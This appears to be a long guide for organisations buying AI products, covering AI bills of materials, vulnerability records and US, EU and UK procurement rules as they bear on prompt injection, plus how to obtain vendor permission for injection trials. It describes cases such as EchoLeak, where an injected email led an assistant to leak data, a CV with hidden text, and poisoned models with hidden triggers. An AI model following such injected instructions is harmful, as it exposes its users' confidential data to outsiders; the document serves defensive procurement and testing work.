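In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission, and Britain's NCSC was one of them. The list adds to the ordinary minimum elements, so an AI product needs both. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

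| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Use for judging injection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory's own author, date, version and signature | Shows who made the entries and how old they are |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use | Can show how outside text gets in and data gets out |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, training, limitations | Identifies the model, so the buyer can find its test results |
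| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, content and sensitivity of the data | Little |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware | Helps with ordinary software flaws |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certificates, security policy, links to known flaws | Can list defences against injection |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance | Can hold an attack success rate |

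The system data flow element is the most useful for assessing injection risk. It covers the points where data enters and leaves, the outside services the system calls, and two-way traffic such as web searches. If Microsoft had supplied this entry for Copilot before EchoLeak, the entry would probably have shown outside email and internal documents going to the same model. It might also have listed the Teams service that carried the data out. But it would probably not have mentioned that the service would fetch any address passed to it, because a vendor can describe only the routes it has noticed.

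The group's examples for the security controls element include "prompt injection controls and tools" for language models and agents. The examples are only illustrations, so a vendor could fill in this element with encryption and access controls and leave injection out. A vendor that does list an injection filter doesn't have to say how many attacks get past it.

The security metrics element has a similar weakness. The group's example is robustness, meaning "resilience against third-party manipulation", but the document does not specify a test or a number of attempts. An entry of "99% robust" would therefore be acceptable, even though a buyer could not interpret it. The buyer should ask for a link to the full test report instead.

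The vulnerability referencing element is a link to a database of known flaws in the model or system, and the vendor may simply link to its own security page. The group included it to help users decide whether to deploy a model with a known risk. Its usefulness for assessing injection risk depends on the quality of the linked records.

The group also considered an element for autonomy, or how much the system decides for itself. It acknowledged that this would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently. The list also has no separate element for tool permissions or human approval, so an agent that drafts replies for a person to send could have the same inventory as a much more dangerous one that sends them itself.

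The whole list is voluntary, whereas parallel duties under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The list may also change soon, since France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects revisions as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A buyer should therefore name the elements it wants instead of asking for "a G7 inventory".

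### One inventory filled in twice

Suppose a city council is considering two products. One is a document summariser that the council would run on its own server with an open-weight model called Alder. The other is a vendor's email agent that uses a hosted model called Birch. The names and entries below are invented. "Check" means the council can verify the entry itself.

| Element | Alder, on the council's server | Status | Birch, inside the vendor's agent | Status |
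|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Alder 27B, release 2.1 | Check | Birch Pro, "latest" | Vendor's word |
| Model hash | Computed from the downloaded file | Check | Unknown | Blank |
| Training properties | "Trained to favour the operator's instructions" | Developer's word | Link to the system card | Developer's word |
| Dataset provenance | "Public web pages and licensed text" | Developer's word | Withheld | Blank |
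| System components | Model, software that runs it, document store | Check | Model, mail connector, search index, filter | Vendor's word |
| System data flow | Staff files in, plain text out, no internet | Check | Mailbox to vendor, vendor to model host, reply to mailbox | Partly check |
| Security controls | No outbound connections, no injection filter | Check | "Prompt injection filter" | Vendor's word |
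| Security metrics | None yet | Blank | "99% of attacks blocked" | Vendor's word |
| Vulnerability referencing | Database for the supporting software, nothing for the model | Check | Link to the vendor's security page | Partly check |

The council wrote most of the Alder inventory from what it could see on its own server. It compared the file's hash with the one the developer published, and the match shows that nobody altered the file after the developer released it. The match isn't evidence about injection risk, because an unaltered model can still follow instructions in a hostile document. The security metrics stay blank until somebody tests the model in this setup.

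The vendor wrote the Birch inventory and reaches the model only through the developer's interface, so "unknown" is the honest entry for the model file's hash. It is also the entry the G7 document specifies for an author without access to the file. Even if the developer supplied a hash, the council would have no file to compare it with, so the entry could not help the council detect a swapped model.

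"Latest" doesn't identify a specific version, since it could refer to one model in October and another in December. The entry also leaves out any fallback model, which matters because in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack in the strongest coding test came through the older Opus 4.8. The council should ask the vendor to list every model that might answer, each as a separate component.

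The two blanks in the Birch column call for different responses. Under CISA's baseline, an inventory's author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. If the vendor doesn't know something, the council has to ask the developer, but if the vendor is withholding it, the council can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. A buyer may also treat an inventory as incomplete if its author withholds essential facts about a component.

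Hosted products also change often. CISA's baseline calls for a new inventory with every version, but the agencies concede that this could overwhelm both supplier and buyer when a cloud service changes constantly. One remedy is an interface that lets the buyer fetch a current inventory. The council would do better to ask for that than for a yearly file.

### Why matching fails for injection

Even if the vendor filled in every Birch entry accurately, the council could not look up the model's susceptibility to injection as it would look up a flaw in an image library. The library's flaw was in one piece of code, which version 4.2 replaced. Susceptibility to injection comes from how the whole model processes text, so there is no faulty part to replace. A developer can train a new model that fails less often, but some attacks will still work. An accurate vulnerability record would have to list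 every version as affected, and it would flag every product that contained a language model.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should seldom get vulnerability numbers (CVEs). The company, which makes AI chips and software, proposes testing whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and repair it. In NVIDIA's view, susceptibility to hostile input fails both tests, because the model is working as its developer trained it and all models share the weakness. The possible exception is a model that somebody deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the poisoned file is a specific item that users can identify and remove.

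The people who run the CVE numbering system tend towards the same view. According to the October 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group had drafted a guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group emphasised that most of the problems arise in applications, not in the models.

NVIDIA is right that a number would add little, but its argument makes the application vendor's job sound easier than it is. NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passes on unchecked queries, not with the database. David C's objection to this comparison applies here too: an application built on a language model has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. Its vendor can block a route for stolen data, but the model remains just as easy to mislead.

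Even if all models share the weakness, they differ greatly in how susceptible they are, as Anthropic's browsing tests showed. Including a measured rate under security metrics is a good way to show these differences, because a vulnerability number records only whether a product has the flaw.

Matching works for some injection flaws in applications. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to 17.6.5 and the first releases of 17.7 and 17.8. A company running GitLab 17.7.2 on its own servers could see that it was affected and move to 17.7.4. But the record covers GitLab's software, not the language model behind the feature, so it would not show whether the same model was also vulnerable inside another company's product.

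The EchoLeak record is much less useful. In GCVE's copy, the product identifier has a wildcard where the version should be, so software that matched on it would flag Copilot both before and after Microsoft's fix. The record also leaves out the model, the email connection and the Teams service, so even a buyer with a complete inventory of Copilot could have matched only the product's name.

Searching public records by type of flaw can miss cases too. The GitLab record is under CWE-1427, a category created for language model prompts, while EchoLeak is under CWE-74, an older category for injection of every kind. A buyer should search both categories and the product's name. The CWE-1427 entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) recommends finding these flaws by attacking the system with known techniques adapted to it. It says a design review can help but works best alongside such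 tests.

### What the inventory is still good for

The model's name and exact version are the most valuable entries. With them, the buyer can find the right system card and see when several products depend on one model. When researchers publish a new attack on Birch, the council can within minutes search its inventories for every product that runs on Birch, and first restrict the one that reads the most outside text. The council can't do this if a vendor writes only "a leading model".

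Ordinary matching still works for the software around the model. NVIDIA gives the example of file formats that can run malicious code when a program loads a model. Flaws like this are in the loading software, which has versions and patches. Ma and colleagues used a public database to find 1,229 flaws in the software libraries they studied. For models, they had to search user discussions instead, and found only 325 issues across 109,211 models. That number is probably low more because records are lacking than because the models are safe.

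A buyer can use the connectors and outside data sources listed in a bill of materials to see where attacks could come from. An entry for "web search" or "shared mailbox" means that strangers can put text in front of the model. If the vendor said the product works only with internal data, the buyer can ask why the entry contradicts that.

A connector's name is rarely enough to judge the risk, though. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. According to *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), installing a third-party MCP server also gives the agent tool names and plain-language descriptions that affect what the agent does. "Calendar connector 1.2" might only read appointments, or it might also invite outsiders to meetings. The buyer needs to know which actions the connector can take and which of them require approval.

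The model reads each connector's description of itself, so a malicious connector can use that description for injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes an "agent bill of materials" that also covers system prompts, stored memory and tool servers. Each server's entry would include a hash and a signature for its description, so a buyer could notice if the description changed.

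In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) proposed a format that records an agent's permissions, autonomy, login rights, approval steps and logs. They described 13 open-source agents in this format and listed 14 categories of risk, such as prompt injection and missing approval. They then checked whether an ordinary software inventory, an AI inventory and their own format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risks that applied. The software inventory had those fields for 10.5% of the risks, the AI inventory for 20.9%, and their own format for 100%.

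The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers designed the format and chose the categories. The two low scores are more believable because the missing fields are largely the ones that the G7 group left out. Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This shows that software can detect recorded changes, but it would miss a new permission that a vendor gave its agent without updating the inventory.

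A buyer can ask for the G7 elements now, before any of these formats becomes standard, and file them with the vendor's questionnaire answers on permissions and limits. Those answers cover much of what the inventory leaves out.

### How complete inventories are in practice

Good evidence of adoption is scarce. CISA reports that more organisations produce and use ordinary software inventories than in 2021, but gives no figures. The G7 list is only seven months old, and nobody seems to have counted how many commercial vendors supply an inventory based on it.

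The largest study of AI inventories measures how much of the necessary information is public. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free OWASP tool to generate inventories in CycloneDX format from the public pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scored each inventory's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 68.7.

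Every inventory listed the model's name and version. Only 16.7% listed technical limitations and only 9.8% included a safety-risk assessment, the two places where a developer would be most likely to mention injection. None recorded the model's level of autonomy.

A filled field can also be worthless. Almost every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer that accepted the completeness score, or checked only that fields were not empty, would have mistaken the placeholders for real descriptions.

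The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The field for intended use was empty in every inventory, though some of the almost 98,000 model pages very likely described one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect which fields appear. The study also covers only models with public pages, so its percentages do not apply to hosted commercial models, whose developers publish system cards but keep the model files private.

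A buyer considering an open-weight model on Hugging Face can run the same tool on it before contacting anyone. The buyer should then check the model's page for anything the tool missed, and ask the developer about any fields that are still empty.

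## What public procurement rules require

A government agency has to follow procurement rules that set out what it must obtain from a vendor and what its contracts must say, while a private buyer can choose how many questionnaires and inventories to collect. Governments wrote most of these rules to protect data, limit bias or avoid dependence on a single supplier, and few mention prompt injection.

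American rules give federal agencies broad rights to test an AI product, but mostly leave each agency to decide whether to test for injection. Britain's code of practice mentions indirect prompt injection but is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its robustness requirements apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, which usually don't include an ordinary email assistant.

### Which products the American rules cover

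Federal agencies must follow memoranda issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-22, sets out the main rules for buying AI. It covers contracts that result from invitations to bid issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

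The memo also exempts any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". An agency has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses that don't involve AI. The memo would probably cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI functions, but not one in which AI only suggests text or corrects spelling.

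An email program with a built-in assistant falls somewhere in between. The program is on general sale and people mainly use it for email, so an agency could reasonably treat it as exempt. But the assistant may read messages from strangers, search confidential files and send replies, and that combination calls for a full review. EchoLeak showed that how common a product is doesn't affect what an attacker could do with it.

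The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, gives the Microsoft Office suite as an example of an exempt product. One officer could read the exemption as covering Copilot when it comes with the suite, while another could treat Copilot as a separate AI product.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has its own contract clause for AI. The June 2026 draft had a similar exemption for language models in common commercial products, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final version instead expressly covers document and productivity tools that use AI, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for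 new contracts* (Will, 2026). An agency that orders an assistant through the GSA may therefore get the clause's protections even if M-25-22 does not apply.

### The right to test under M-25-22

For a buyer, the most useful part of M-25-22 is its testing requirements. AGORA's public archive has the full list in *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025). Agencies must test the products on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let the agency keep evaluating the product, for example every quarter. The agency must use its own test data, which should be hidden from the vendor and as close as possible to real data. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time.

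Keeping the test data secret is also good practice when testing for prompt injection. OpenAI's model did much better against the attacker it had trained with than against Gray Swan's attacks, and a vendor that knew an agency's attacks could prepare for them in the same way. Realistic data for an email assistant would also include messages from strangers. But the memo's main text never mentions prompt injection or adversarial attacks. Its standard is whether the product is "fit for purpose", which an agency could judge by checking only how well the assistant summarises harmless emails.

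An agency may let the vendor do the testing when that is more appropriate. It must then monitor the vendor closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce. A report that gives the product version, the settings and the number of attempts per scenario could meet this standard, but a vendor's statement that it red-teams regularly could not.

The memo is weaker on changes after the sale. It encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that agencies consider asking for notice before a vendor adds AI features. Both measures are optional, though they would help because a product's resistance to injection can change with every update.

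Before an agency uses an AI system, an official must grant it an "authorization to operate", a formal decision to accept the system's security risks. The official can refuse if nobody has tested for injection, but M-25-22 does not require the official to ask whether anyone has.

### Disclosures written for bias

The other main memo is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in which Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Language models that agencies buy must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The memo is in force and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB acts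 (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

For each language model, the agency has to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, it can ask for more, including information about training, test results and changes other companies made to the model.

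Of the basic documents, only the card is likely to contain a measured attack success rate, and whether it does depends on the developer. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes several injection tests, but a card that covered only accuracy and political balance could still satisfy the memo. Even a good card describes only the model, not the mail connector, link filter and permissions that the application vendor has added.

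The Department of Energy's letter shows how one agency carries out the memo. Its examples of independent testing are prompt-pair bias analysis, which compares a model's answers to two versions of a request that differ in one respect, and tests of how the model handles ambiguity and whether its behaviour drifts over time. None of these tests involves an attacker. The letter also makes compliance with the two principles a condition of eligibility and payment, and a breach can end the contract. A vendor with limited time therefore has more reason to document its model's neutrality than its resistance to prompt injection.

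### The GSA's contract clause

The GSA published drafts of its clause in March and June 2026 and the final text in late September. The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which means the GSA can use it immediately and put it through formal rulemaking later. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that the GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November.

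The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but several of its terms are useful against injection. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the product as deployed and configured for its users, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces. Testing the deployed product might have exposed the faulty link filter in EchoLeak, which a test of the model alone could not have found.

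These assessments cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as quoted by Will. Injection fits under safety, and the last item lets the government include it in any case. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including any standard vendor terms that may forbid customers to attack the product. But it only grants a right to automated tests. A fixed set of attacks clearly qualifies, and an automated attacker like Gray Swan's Shade probably does. An agency that wants to hire people to attack the product should get separate permission.

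The contractor must also notify the government of a material change that weakens the product's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The notice is due within seven days after the contractor identifies the change, so it is not advance warning, as Zava points out. If an update in January makes an assistant easier to hijack and the contractor discovers this in March, the agency might not hear about it until the middle of March, even though the contractor met the deadline. A contractor that never tests for injection might never identify the change, so the duty works best when the contract also requires regular testing.

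When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one while the old one is still available. The minimum is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring an older Claude Sonnet model on 30 November 2026. A contractor that took all five business days to pass this on would have left its customer 54 days to test the replacement.

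For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system took, the models it routed requests to, the sources it retrieved and the human reviewers who had access. After a suspected attack, the agency could use the list of sources to find which email carried the injected instruction, and the routing record to check whether a fallback model answered. But the contractor must provide this information only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a required capability does not exist when the contract is awarded, the contractor may develop it afterwards and offer a substitute in the meantime. An agency should therefore ask for a sample record during the trial.

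The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the performance problem, so an agency that learns of a new attack now has more freedom to turn the product off before investigating.

The earlier drafts also show how a rule written for another purpose can affect security. According to Pullin and colleagues, the March draft barred a system from refusing to produce outputs based on the contractor's discretionary policies. Many safeguards work by refusing or blocking suspicious requests, so a contractor might have had to choose between keeping its filters and complying with the contract. The GSA dropped this term in June.

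The clause applies to a model developer only if the developer handles government data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers usually does. If the application vendor runs an open-weight model itself, the developer never receives the data and has no obligations to the agency under the clause. The agency then depends on whatever the developer has chosen to publish about prompt injection.

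### FedRAMP and the end of software attestation

FedRAMP is the US federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, so that agencies do not each have to repeat the whole security review. Independent assessors usually check a service against controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The current revision of the catalogue dates from 2020, two years before the term "prompt injection" came into use. In 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI assistants for federal workers, but this only means that it reviews them sooner.

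An authorisation is good evidence about access controls, encryption and patching. If the assessor also ran a penetration test, the agency should ask whether the testers hid instructions in emails and documents or only attacked the servers. NIST has not finished its planned overlays for language model assistants and agents, but they could eventually make testing with hidden instructions routine.

After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached government networks through a software update, OMB required agencies to obtain a document from software producers attesting that they followed secure development practices. OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, according to *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) made the head of each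 agency responsible for the security of the software on its network.

GovCIO's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting* reported that agencies may still ask for a software bill of materials. The loss of the form matters little for prompt injection, because the form covered how a company wrote its software, and a carefully written assistant can still follow instructions in a hostile email. Each agency now writes its own security requirements, so it can include injection if someone there knows to ask.

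### One agency buys an email assistant

To see how the rules described above apply, suppose an office in the Department of Energy wants an agent that reads staff email, drafts replies and files attachments. The office orders the agent through the GSA's schedule in December 2026, after the GSA has added the new clause.

The contracting officer first decides whether AI is a predominant function of the product. This agent is sold separately from the email program, so AI counts as a predominant function. The office that wants the agent then completes an AI impact assessment, which rates the purchase as low, moderate or high impact. A system is high impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. An agent that drafts emails would probably get a lower rating, in which case it would not need written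 agreement from the department's chief AI officer or cybersecurity approval before award.

Like a ranking of suppliers by importance, this rating ignores who can put text in front of the agent.

The invitation to bid has to ask for performance thresholds, a plan for testing and reducing bias, a description of the product's security and the vendor's procedure for announcing updates. The office then tests the candidates as far as practicable and chooses one. If everybody follows the rules, its file at award looks like this:

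| Document | Who wrote it | What it says about injection |
|---|---|---|
| AI impact assessment | The office | Has a cybersecurity heading, under which the author may or may not raise injection |
| Bias testing and mitigation plan | Vendor | Nothing |
| Acceptable use policy and user guidance | Vendor or model developer | Perhaps a warning to check the agent's work |
| Model or system card | Model developer | Possibly attack success rates for the model, but not for this agent |
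| Security architecture and certificates | Vendor and its auditors | Possibly a mention of filters, seldom with failure rates |
| FedRAMP authorisation, if the agent is a cloud service | Independent assessor and the government | Little, unless the assessor tested for it |
| Results of the office's own tests | The office | Whatever the office chose to test |
| Bill of materials, if the office asked for one | Vendor | The model's name and perhaps the routes for outside text |
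| Contract, with the GSA and neutrality clauses | Government and vendor | Rights to test the agent and to hear about weaker guardrails |

Before the agent goes into use, the department must also test it for "accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness", and an official must authorise it. The letter separately requires contractors to "protect against adversarial manipulation". This requirement covers prompt injection, but the letter sets no test or acceptable failure rate for it, so a vendor could claim to comply just by having a filter.

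The office could therefore complete every step without anybody sending the agent a hostile email. It can prevent this without new powers. In the invitation to bid, it can define adversarial manipulation to include instructions hidden in emails, attachments and shared files. It can also ask vendors how many such attacks they tried and how many succeeded, then include similar messages in the tests it already has to run.

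### Defence purchases and California

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 comes closer to covering prompt injection. It requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries, and to build on its existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. The section binds only the department, so contractors don't have to comply with the framework until the department writes it into their contracts. Until then, a defence buyer should state its own prompt injection requirements.

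California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed order N-5-26 in March 2026. It directs state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. A vendor could have excellent safeguards in all three areas and still sell an assistant that follows injected instructions to forward confidential mail to a stranger, so a California agency would have to ask about injection separately.

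### The EU's AI Act and model clauses

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not use the term "prompt injection", but an email that makes an assistant leak a file fits well among the attempts that systems must resist.

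High-risk uses under the Act include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The recruiter's tool that approved a candidate because of hidden text in a CV would very likely be high-risk. A general email assistant usually would not be, even if it had access to far more confidential data. The Act sorts systems mainly by their effect on people's safety and rights, so a buyer cannot use its categories to judge exposure to injection.

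Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give the organisation using it instructions that include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity it tested for. These instructions could be very useful, although the Act sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts for the tests. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider checks its own compliance before sale, and national authorities can investigate later.

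These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. A public buyer should confirm the date for its category before relying on Article 15.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have had separate duties. Under Article 53, a developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and information about its training data, but it need not include results from prompt injection tests. The developer provides it to the application vendor, not to the agency that buys the finished product,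 so the agency has to ask the vendor to pass it on.

Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing. They answer to the Commission's AI Office for this, and a buyer has no right to see results that the developer has not published.

Public buyers can get some of these protections earlier through the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which procurement specialists working with the Commission updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for other systems. The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, into promises from the supplier to the buyer. A city can use that version even for an email assistant that the Act does not class as high-risk, though the supplier may charge more or refuse. The buyer still has to add a test for prompt injection.

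### Britain's code of practice

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs its own security guidance. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should test models and systems before release, and it recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to AI. It also divides responsibilities between developers and the organisations that operate the systems, which helps a buyer work out whom to ask.

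ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard is easier to use in a tender than a government code, because suppliers in different countries can follow the same text.

The code is voluntary, so a British public buyer gets its protections only by writing them into the tender. Even then, a supplier can comply with a principle about testing and still sell a model with a high failure rate, so the buyer should ask for the test report as well as the statement of compliance.

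Here is how the rules compare:

| Rule | What the public buyer gets | Does it name injection or similar attacks? | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | Tests before award and rights to test later | Not in its main text | The agency, or the vendor under supervision | In force |
| OMB M-26-04 | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance, feedback route | No, it concerns truthfulness and neutrality | Largely the vendor | In force until December 2027 |
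| GSA clause | Tests of the deployed product, notices, records of agents' actions | Covers weakened guardrails, and the agency can add injection tests | The agency | In effect, formal rulemaking to follow |
| FedRAMP | A reusable security authorisation | Not in the general controls | Independent assessor | In force |
| OMB M-26-05 | Whatever security evidence the agency decides to require | Left to the agency | The agency | In force, attestation form withdrawn |
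| Section 1513 | A future framework for defence contracts | Yes, tampering by adversaries | Depends on the framework | Law, needs contract rules |
| California N-5-26 | Future vendor certifications | No | Depends on the certifications | Order signed in March 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Stated levels of robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems | Yes, manipulated inputs | Mostly the provider | Law, Commission proposed a later start |
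| AI Act, Article 53 | Nothing directly, since the documents go to the application vendor | No | AI Office | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU model clauses | Contractual promises based on the Act | Follow the Act's wording | The buyer | Voluntary |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Security principles to cite in a tender | Yes, indirect prompt injection | The buyer, or a tester it trusts | Voluntary |

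### Self-evaluation, old contracts and the case for light rules

In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. Hickok was writing about bias, but both problems are at least as serious for prompt injection. A vendor that tests its own product chooses which attacks to try and when to stop, and Anthropic's coding tests showed that a model can look safe until someone uses a stronger attacker.

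Existing contracts matter because vendors keep adding AI features to software that agencies already have. Under the Department of Energy's letter, contracting officers should add the neutrality clause to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest when they next extend the contract. If a contract signed in August 2025 were first due for extension in August 2028, an officer could wait until eight months after M-26-04 had lapsed. The GSA also lets contracting officers decide whether to add its clause to existing contracts. An assistant added through a routine update could therefore be covered by neither set of terms for years.

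Officials and suppliers have argued for keeping the rules light. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a statement from the White House (2025). When OMB dropped the attestation form, it argued that the old process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*). The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked the GSA for a phased timetable and lower compliance burdens in its June draft (PSC, 2026).

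Stakeholders were still divided over the final clause. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, which saw "many improvements" but also terms that could keep technology companies out of the public market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and wanted requirements that contractors can understand. The same objection applies to "adversarial manipulation" when it is undefined.

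The cost argument is strongest for small suppliers. If an outside assessment cost $50,000, for example, it would equal half the value of a $100,000 contract but only 0.5% of a $10 million one. If such costs drive small suppliers away, agencies may end up with products from a few large suppliers that are all vulnerable to the same injection technique.

OMB was also right that paperwork can replace security work. Most of the documents in the Energy example would take a vendor time to prepare and reveal almost nothing about how a model handles hostile emails. But this objection doesn't apply to tests. A small vendor could give an agency a two-week trial account for much less than the cost of another certificate, and the agency would learn more from the trial.

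Testing shifts work to the agency, and many agencies have few people who can do it. M-25-22 partly addresses this by directing the GSA to build an online repository where agencies can share tools and resources for buying AI, and by barring contract terms that prevent agencies from disclosing test results internally. If one agency wrote a good set of hostile emails and kept it from vendors, others could run it on the models they are considering. Agencies would have to replace the attacks regularly because vendors would eventually learn what was in them.

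## Testing the candidates before signing

A trial measures how the product handles hostile text while doing the buyer's own work with the buyer's own permissions, which system cards and questionnaires leave out. US agencies must run a trial where practicable. A private buyer has just as much reason to run one if the product reads outside text, holds private data and can take actions.

The order of work matters. The buyer first gets permission, then builds a copy of the intended use with fake data, decides what will count as a successful attack, and runs the same attacks on every candidate. It brings in someone to invent new attacks only after these steps. This section uses the example of a city council choosing an email agent.

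### Getting permission

Planting an instruction in a test email is an attack on the vendor's product, and several large vendors forbid this unless the customer asks first. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorisation, and gives prompt injection as an example. The policy exempts tests of systems that the user owns or operates, but only from its rules on breaking into computers and networks. The rules also cover people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product. The council could therefore break Anthropic's rules by testing a vendor's agent built on Claude, even if the vendor had agreed.

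OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking". An injection trial fits both descriptions. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners, so a buyer can ask for one. It is worth asking because the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement forbids customers to bypass safety mitigations, and a customer who does so loses the protection of the clause ruling out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers contain the same ban, though the GSA's new AI clause overrides conflicting terms where it applies.

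Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits circumventing safety filters, with possible exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. According to a help page on the policy, Google looks for prompt injections as a sign of misuse, so testing a model without telling Google first could get the buyer's account flagged.

Microsoft is more welcoming, and its rules for security testing encourage customers to try to bypass the restrictions on its AI models, as long as they stay inside their own tenant (their separate area of Microsoft's cloud). But the rules also prohibit automated tests that generate excessive traffic, and any use of a flaw beyond the first proof that it exists. A trial that measures a success rate has to exploit the same weakness hundreds of times. Microsoft may well not object to this in a test tenant, but its purchase terms still apply, and asking for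 written confirmation takes little effort. Microsoft has not required advance approval for penetration tests on Azure since 2017, but it does not extend that waiver to its other cloud services.

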